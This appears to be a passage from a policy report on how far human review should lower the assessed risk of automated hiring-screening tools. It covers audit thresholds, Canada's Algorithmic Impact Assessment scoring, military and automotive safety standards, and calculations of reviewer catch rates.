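Setting a higher limit reduces false alarms but makes the audit more likely to miss a real increase in mistakes. Suppose that normally 3.5% of rejected applicants are suitable, and the alarm goes off when an audit of 100 files finds eight or more. About one audit in 40 will give a false alarm, but if the rate doubles to 7%, the audit will detect the change only 40% of the time. With 400 files and a limit of 22, false alarms are about as rare, and the audit detects a doubling about 90% of the time.

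Running many checks also produces false alarms. If an employer runs ten independent checks each week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off in about 40% of weeks. Lonkar divides the acceptable chance of error among the checks, so a 5% total would allow 0.5% for each. Each check then has to allow larger deviations before it goes off, so it is better to run a few checks that matter than many.

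For the tool in the example, the rules might look like this:

| Check | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Test files, rerun weekly and after every update | A file that was well clear of the cut-off crosses it | Pause automatic rejections |
| Audit of 400 rejected files | 22 or more suitable people | Pause automatic rejections and search for similar cases |
| Adverse impact ratio before human review | Below 0.8, with a gap too large to be likely by chance | Pause automatic rejections and audit the affected group |
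| Share of 1,000 applicants advanced | Below 11.5% or above 18.5% | Rerun the test files and look for the cause |

Pausing automatic rejections doesn't have to stop hiring. The tool can keep scoring applications and recruiters can keep interviewing, while the people it would have rejected wait for someone to read their files. In the example, reading those files takes up to 42.5 hours for one vacancy. Because that is so much work, a manager who is short of staff should not decide whether to act on an alarm.

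Any recruiter or technician who sees a serious fault should be able to pause the rejections, because losing some time to an unnecessary pause is better than rejecting people through a fault nobody notices. Only one named person, who is not responsible for filling the vacancies, should be able to restart the rejections, and only after seeing the tool pass the test files again.

If a screening tool passed a check on 1 June and failed one on 30 June, every rejection in between is suspect. The employer should review those rejections, starting with the kind of applicant the tool got wrong. It can do this only if it has kept the applications, the scores and the version of the tool that produced them.

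## How much should human involvement lower the assessed risk?

An organisation assessing the risk of a screening tool should first estimate the mistakes the tool would cause without human review, and then subtract only those that reviewers catch in tests. Existing rules mostly work differently. Some don't class a system as risky at all if a person makes the decision. Others partly lower the assessed risk according to how much control people have. The second approach makes more sense, but Canada's scheme for government decisions, probably the best-known example, gives little weight to whether reviewers catch anything.

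### Why a gate is a poor measure of risk

The UK's test of meaningful human involvement and the EU's rule on solely automated decisions are both pass-or-fail tests. Such tests are a reasonable way to settle which applicants can demand a fresh review, but organisations go wrong when they treat passing as proof that their process is low-risk.

Suppose two employers use the same tool, which rejects 30 of every 100 suitable applicants. Recruiters at both firms consider every file, so both would pass a test for genuine human involvement. Recruiters at the first firm correct 60% of the wrong rejections, while those at the second correct 10%. Leaving aside any new mistakes the recruiters make, 12 of every 100 suitable applicants are still rejected at the first firm and 27 at the second.

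A gate also gives organisations a reason to overstate their reviewers' work. In guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the EU's data protection regulators warn that an organisation cannot escape the rule "by fabricating human involvement". Honest mistakes are probably more common than fabrication, judging by what the ICO found among UK employers.

The EU's AI Act mostly avoids this problem because it treats software that scores applicants as high-risk even when HR staff make the final decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes one such hiring system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also starts from the risk. In its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026), it asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people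 is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

### How Canada scores a system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire, before they use software to make or support decisions about people. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply even when "an officer makes the final decision". The guide's examples include a CV-screening tool that selects the best candidates for interview. The rules do not bind private employers.

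The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how it reduces that risk, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score puts the system in one of four impact levels. The table lists the main requirements for each level, taken from the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

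| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Who may decide | Outside experts consulted | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | The software alone | None | No requirement |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The software alone | At least one | No requirement |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | At least one | The head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | At least two | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

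The Government of Canada amended the Directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the distinction between Levels II and III. The draft added that people should be able to override the software at every level, and that departments should record overrides and use them to find problems. Under the current guidance, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

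This order has an advantage over a gate because the measures that a level requires, including a human decision, do not change the level. A department that puts an officer in charge of a Level III system, as the rules require, can't then argue that the officer makes it a Level II system.

The 15% deduction partly undoes this. A system with a risk score of 90 out of 169 (53%) is in Level III. If it earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, its score falls to 76.5 (45%), which puts it in Level II, where the software may decide alone. The deduction has the same effect on any score from about 86 to 99. The 77 points cover measures such as consultation, data quality, privacy and appeals. A department can therefore remove the need for a human decision by doing well on privacy, although privacy measures don't correct wrong refusals.

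### What the questionnaire asks about people

The questionnaire asks whether the software replaces or assists a decision-maker. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists two possible answers. Under full automation, the system makes the decision. Under partial automation, it supports an officer with assessments, recommendations or intermediate decisions, whether the officer reads every page or approves 300 recommendations an hour.

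The answer also has little effect on the score. In IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for its work permit tools, which used an older version of the form, partial automation added 2 points, while development by a different part of the department added 4 and combining data from several sources added another 4. Each level now spans about 42 points, so even if full automation scored several points more than partial, the difference would rarely change a system's level.

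Human involvement lowered the work permit score less visibly. IRCC rated the tools' impact on applicants' rights, equality, health and economic interests as "little to no", at 1 point each. It explained the ratings by noting that the tools can only approve eligibility and, for applicants' rights, that officers make every final decision. Elsewhere on the form, IRCC said the stakes of the decisions were very high. In effect, it used the gate argument inside a graded scheme, because it treated the officers' role as a reason to give the minimum impact rating without estimating how often officers decide correctly.

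The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used the same version of the form to assess its pilot of Knockri, software that interviews job candidates and scores their answers. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the pilot a risk score of 33. The department had 37 points for reducing risk, so it got the 15% deduction, which lowered the score to 28, in Level I. IRCC had 35 of those points, only two fewer, and got no deduction.

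The pilot's plan for human review was good. The department intended to review every candidate regardless of score, compare a sample of scores with human ratings, and let candidates choose an in-person assessment instead. But Level I required none of these measures, and a manager with ten times as many candidates could drop the review without breaking the rule on human decisions. The department would have to update the risk assessment if the tool's scope changed. In the EU, a tool like this would be classified as high-risk.

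Three other features make the score a weak guide for screening:

- One question covers the impact of people "being wrongfully included or overlooked", so a department gives a single answer for false acceptances and false rejections.
- A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For risk questions, this rewards departments for not finding out.
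- Departments assess themselves. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that an official in charge of the scheme acknowledged differences in quality and suggested that technical staff alone may be poorly equipped to judge effects on rights.

Departments also have some say over which tools they assess. IRCC lists the software that assigns study permit applications to officers as needing no assessment because, it says, such tools neither recommend nor make decisions, though sorting alone can affect how long people wait. The scope guide is broader and can cover systems built on rules that staff wrote from experience, if they assist an officer's judgment.

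### Control in military and car safety standards

Safety engineers have graded human control for decades. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, was published in 2012 and last amended in 2023. It sorts software into five control categories. The category and the severity of the possible harm together determine how thoroughly engineers must check the software. The last column below shows the required level of checking for "critical" harm, the second most severe of the standard's four classes. The hiring examples are analogies.

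| Control category | What can prevent the harm | Similar arrangement in hiring | Required rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Nobody can step in in time | Rejection emails go out at once | 1 (highest) |
| Semi-autonomous | There is time to detect the fault and step in | Emails go out on Friday unless a recruiter stops them | 2 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Someone must complete the command, and several independent safeguards exist | A recruiter makes each rejection and others check it independently | 3 |
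| Influential | The operator uses the information but need not act to avoid harm | The tool adds background notes to files recruiters read in full | 4 |
| No safety impact | Not applicable | The tool books interview rooms | 5 (none) |

At the highest level of rigour, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and test the software in depth, while at level 4 they only run safety tests. When the harm could be catastrophic, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both need the highest level, so a person's chance to step in does not reduce the rigour required.

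The third category is the most useful for screening. It requires independent safeguards as well as a person who completes the command. A recruiter who sees a low score and clicks "reject" completes the command but is hardly an independent check. The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk, with procedures and training last, after design changes. An employer following that order would delete an unfair criterion from its tool before training recruiters to watch for its effects.

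The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic systems in cars, rates each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to the situation, and how controllable it is. A hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and "normally controllable" if between 90% and 99% could. Below 90%, the driver's control does not lower the assessed risk. For the most severe and frequent hazards, each step up in controllability lowers the safety requirements by one grade.

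Engineers can support the middle rating by testing 20 drivers. If all 20 cope, the test shows with 95% confidence that at least about 85% of drivers would. When engineers rate a hazard, they can count the driver only to the extent that real drivers can cope, and they must leave out the safety mechanisms they plan to build into the system.

Little of this transfers directly to hiring. A driver feels the car pull to one side and has a strong personal reason to correct it, while a recruiter doesn't notice a missing applicant and suffers nothing. Both standards deal mainly with physical harm, so their severity classes do not fit a lost job opportunity. The 90% limit was meant for drivers facing one hazard, not reviewers facing hundreds of files. Copying it would be too strict, because a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong rejections would get no credit even though the applicants they rescue benefit.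 But employers could copy the practice of testing whether people can control a hazard before relying on them to do it.

### How much difference reviewers make

In the hiring example, the tool falsely rejects 30 of 100 suitable applicants and advances the other 70. Suppose reviewers read every file. They catch a share k of the 30 mistakes, and wrongly reject 5% of the 70, which is 3.5 people on average. The number of suitable people rejected after review is then:

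30(1 − k) + 3.5

| Catch rate (k) | Suitable people rejected | Change from no review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.5 | 68% fewer |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 38% fewer |
| 0.1 | 30.5 | 2% more |
| 0 | 33.5 | 12% more |

Review reduces false rejections only if k, the share of the tool's wrongful rejections that reviewers catch, is above 3.5/30, or about 12%. That threshold is low, but it rises quickly as the tool improves. If a better tool rejected only 5 of the 100 suitable applicants, reviewers who wrongly rejected 5% of the other 95 would have to catch 95% of the tool's mistakes to break even. An employer that replaces its tool therefore cannot keep the credit it received for review.

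The catch rate, k, has to include mistakes in files that nobody opened. Reviewers who recognise 80% of the mistakes they see, but read only a random fifth of the rejected files, catch 16% of the mistakes in those files, so k is 0.16. If they still read every file the tool advanced, 28.7 suitable people are rejected, hardly fewer than without review.

False acceptances need their own calculation. The tool advances 80 unsuitable people and correctly rejects 820. If reviewers catch half of the 80 but wrongly advance 5% of the 820, there are 40 + 41 = 81 false acceptances, one more than without review. The same reviewers could have a k of 0.8 for rejections, and would then deserve a lot of credit for reducing false rejections but none for reducing false acceptances. A single rating for "human oversight" would hide this difference.

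### When people and software make the same mistakes

The tool's and the recruiter's error rates can be multiplied only if the recruiter is no more likely to miss the suitable applicants the tool missed than any others. In that case, if the tool misses 30% of suitable applicants and a recruiter working alone misses 20%, only 6% should be missed by both.

Suppose the tool rejects 30 of 100 suitable applicants, and a recruiter reading all 100 files would reject 20. The recruiter rereads only the files the tool rejected. If their mistakes are independent, six of the recruiter's 20 are among the tool's 30, so six suitable applicants stay rejected. If the recruiter finds the same applicants difficult as the tool does, the overlap could be 18, and 18 would stay rejected. The recruiter's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but k, the share of the tool's wrong rejections that the recruiter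 corrects, falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

In hiring, the tool and the recruiter are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A CV that leaves out a licence can mislead both. A tool trained on recruiters' past decisions may reproduce their errors, and an unfair criterion affects the judgments of both if both apply it. Showing the recruiter the tool's score adds to the problem, because a wrong score can lead the recruiter to the same wrong decision. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict safety requirement between two components only if they show that the components are sufficiently independent. Employers should need similar evidence before they multiply the tool's error rate by the recruiter's.

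The tool and the recruiter can also share fewer errors than chance would predict. A recruiter who phones applicants to ask about missing qualifications has information the tool lacked, and may be especially good at finding the people it missed. To find out how much the errors overlap, an employer has to test the recruiter on the tool's mistakes, because the two separate error rates don't show this.

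### Crediting only what tests show

The safest approach is to assess the tool's risk without human review, then lower it according to the share of errors that reviewers have been measured to catch, with separate measurements for rejections and acceptances. This fits the definition used by Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that overseers can also introduce errors, so the assessment has to count those against the reduction.

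Suppose an employer hides 20 suitable test files among the rejections and reviewers reverse 16. The estimate of k is 0.8, but with so few files, the 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.94. A cautious assessor would use the lower end, which gives 30 × 0.44 + 3.5 = 16.7 false rejections instead of 9.5. More test files would narrow the interval, which gives the employer a reason to keep testing. The 5% rate of new mistakes should also be tested, by hiding suitable files among those the tool advanced.

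For a ranking tool, the assessor should count everyone below the point where recruiters usually stop reading as rejected.

The hardest problem is getting realistic test files, because planted files may be easier to spot than the tool's actual mistakes. If all 20 belong to conventional candidates whom the tool would have advanced, the test shows little about whether reviewers would recognise the former ship's officer. The files of suitable candidates found by auditing real rejections make better tests, though there will be few at first.

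A new system has no measured catch rate, so its human review should get no credit yet. This holds even when the reviewers are experienced, because experience with an old tool is weak evidence about a new one. The employer could measure the rate in a pilot where recruiters decide every case and the tool's scores have no effect. Measured rates go out of date, so the employer should repeat the test after any major change.

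If good human review lowered the assessed risk and so reduced an employer's duties, the employer might no longer have to review, and the lower risk rating would then be wrong. Employers should therefore track the error rate both with and without review. The rate without review should determine how much review, testing and help with appeals the system needs, and the rate with review should determine whether the system is good enough to use. Canada's rule that required measures do not change a system's impact level follows the same logic, but its 15% deduction does not.

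### A person who listens and answers for the decision

Many people would object that this treats a human decision-maker only as a check for errors. An applicant may want somebody who can explain the rejection, listen to a reason the form had no space for, and answer for the decision if it was wrong. The Canadian Directive defines procedural fairness as a legal requirement that grows with the decision's importance to the person affected. On this view, replacing an officer with more accurate software could still be a loss.

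This objection is correct that the catch rate is an incomplete measure, partly because it misses some improvements in accuracy. An applicant who can explain that "bosun" means supervising a deck crew may correct a mistake that no reviewer would have found by reading the CV, and a test with planted files doesn't measure such corrections. The employer can record how often applicants' explanations change a decision and count those corrections separately. Being heard also matters to people who are still rejected, which error rates don't measure.

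Human involvement does not by itself justify lowering the assessed risk of error. If a sympathetic recruiter interviews applicants but never changes a decision, just as many suitable people are left without a job. It is better to treat explanation, a hearing and a responsible decision-maker as separate requirements. Employers then could not use a polite appeals process to offset a high error rate, or a low error rate to justify refusing to hear applicants. Canada's form combines these requirements with the risk of error by counting points for recourse towards the deduction.

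A nominal reviewer provides neither benefit. Someone who approves 850 rejections without opening them has heard nobody and can't explain any of the decisions.

### Taking the blame without having control

Such a reviewer can still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude stalled the plane. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and the situation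 they faced.

A recruiter could end up in a similar position if the employer sets a target of 200 files an hour, the recruiter approves what the tool suggests, and an applicant later proves discrimination. The recruiter's name is on the rejection, but the people who chose the tool and set the target had far more influence over the decision. Gaube and colleagues describe this as giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so.

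In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to justify using flawed tools. Green proposes that agencies be required to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. Giving credit for human involvement only on the basis of measured catch rates addresses the evidence for oversight, but not whether the algorithm is appropriate. A tool that infers personality from a video interview might be the wrong way to choose staff even if reviewers caught most of its mistakes.

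Measuring how many mistakes reviewers catch gives them some protection from blame. If tests show that recruiters catch 80% of mistakes at 20 files an hour and 10% at 200, a manager who sets the target at 200 has chosen the lower catch rate, and there is a record of it. The Canadian Directive places responsibility at about the right level, since it makes the senior official in charge of the programme answer for the assessment, the training and the human involvement. Employers could do the same by having whoever sets the number of files per hour sign the risk assessment.
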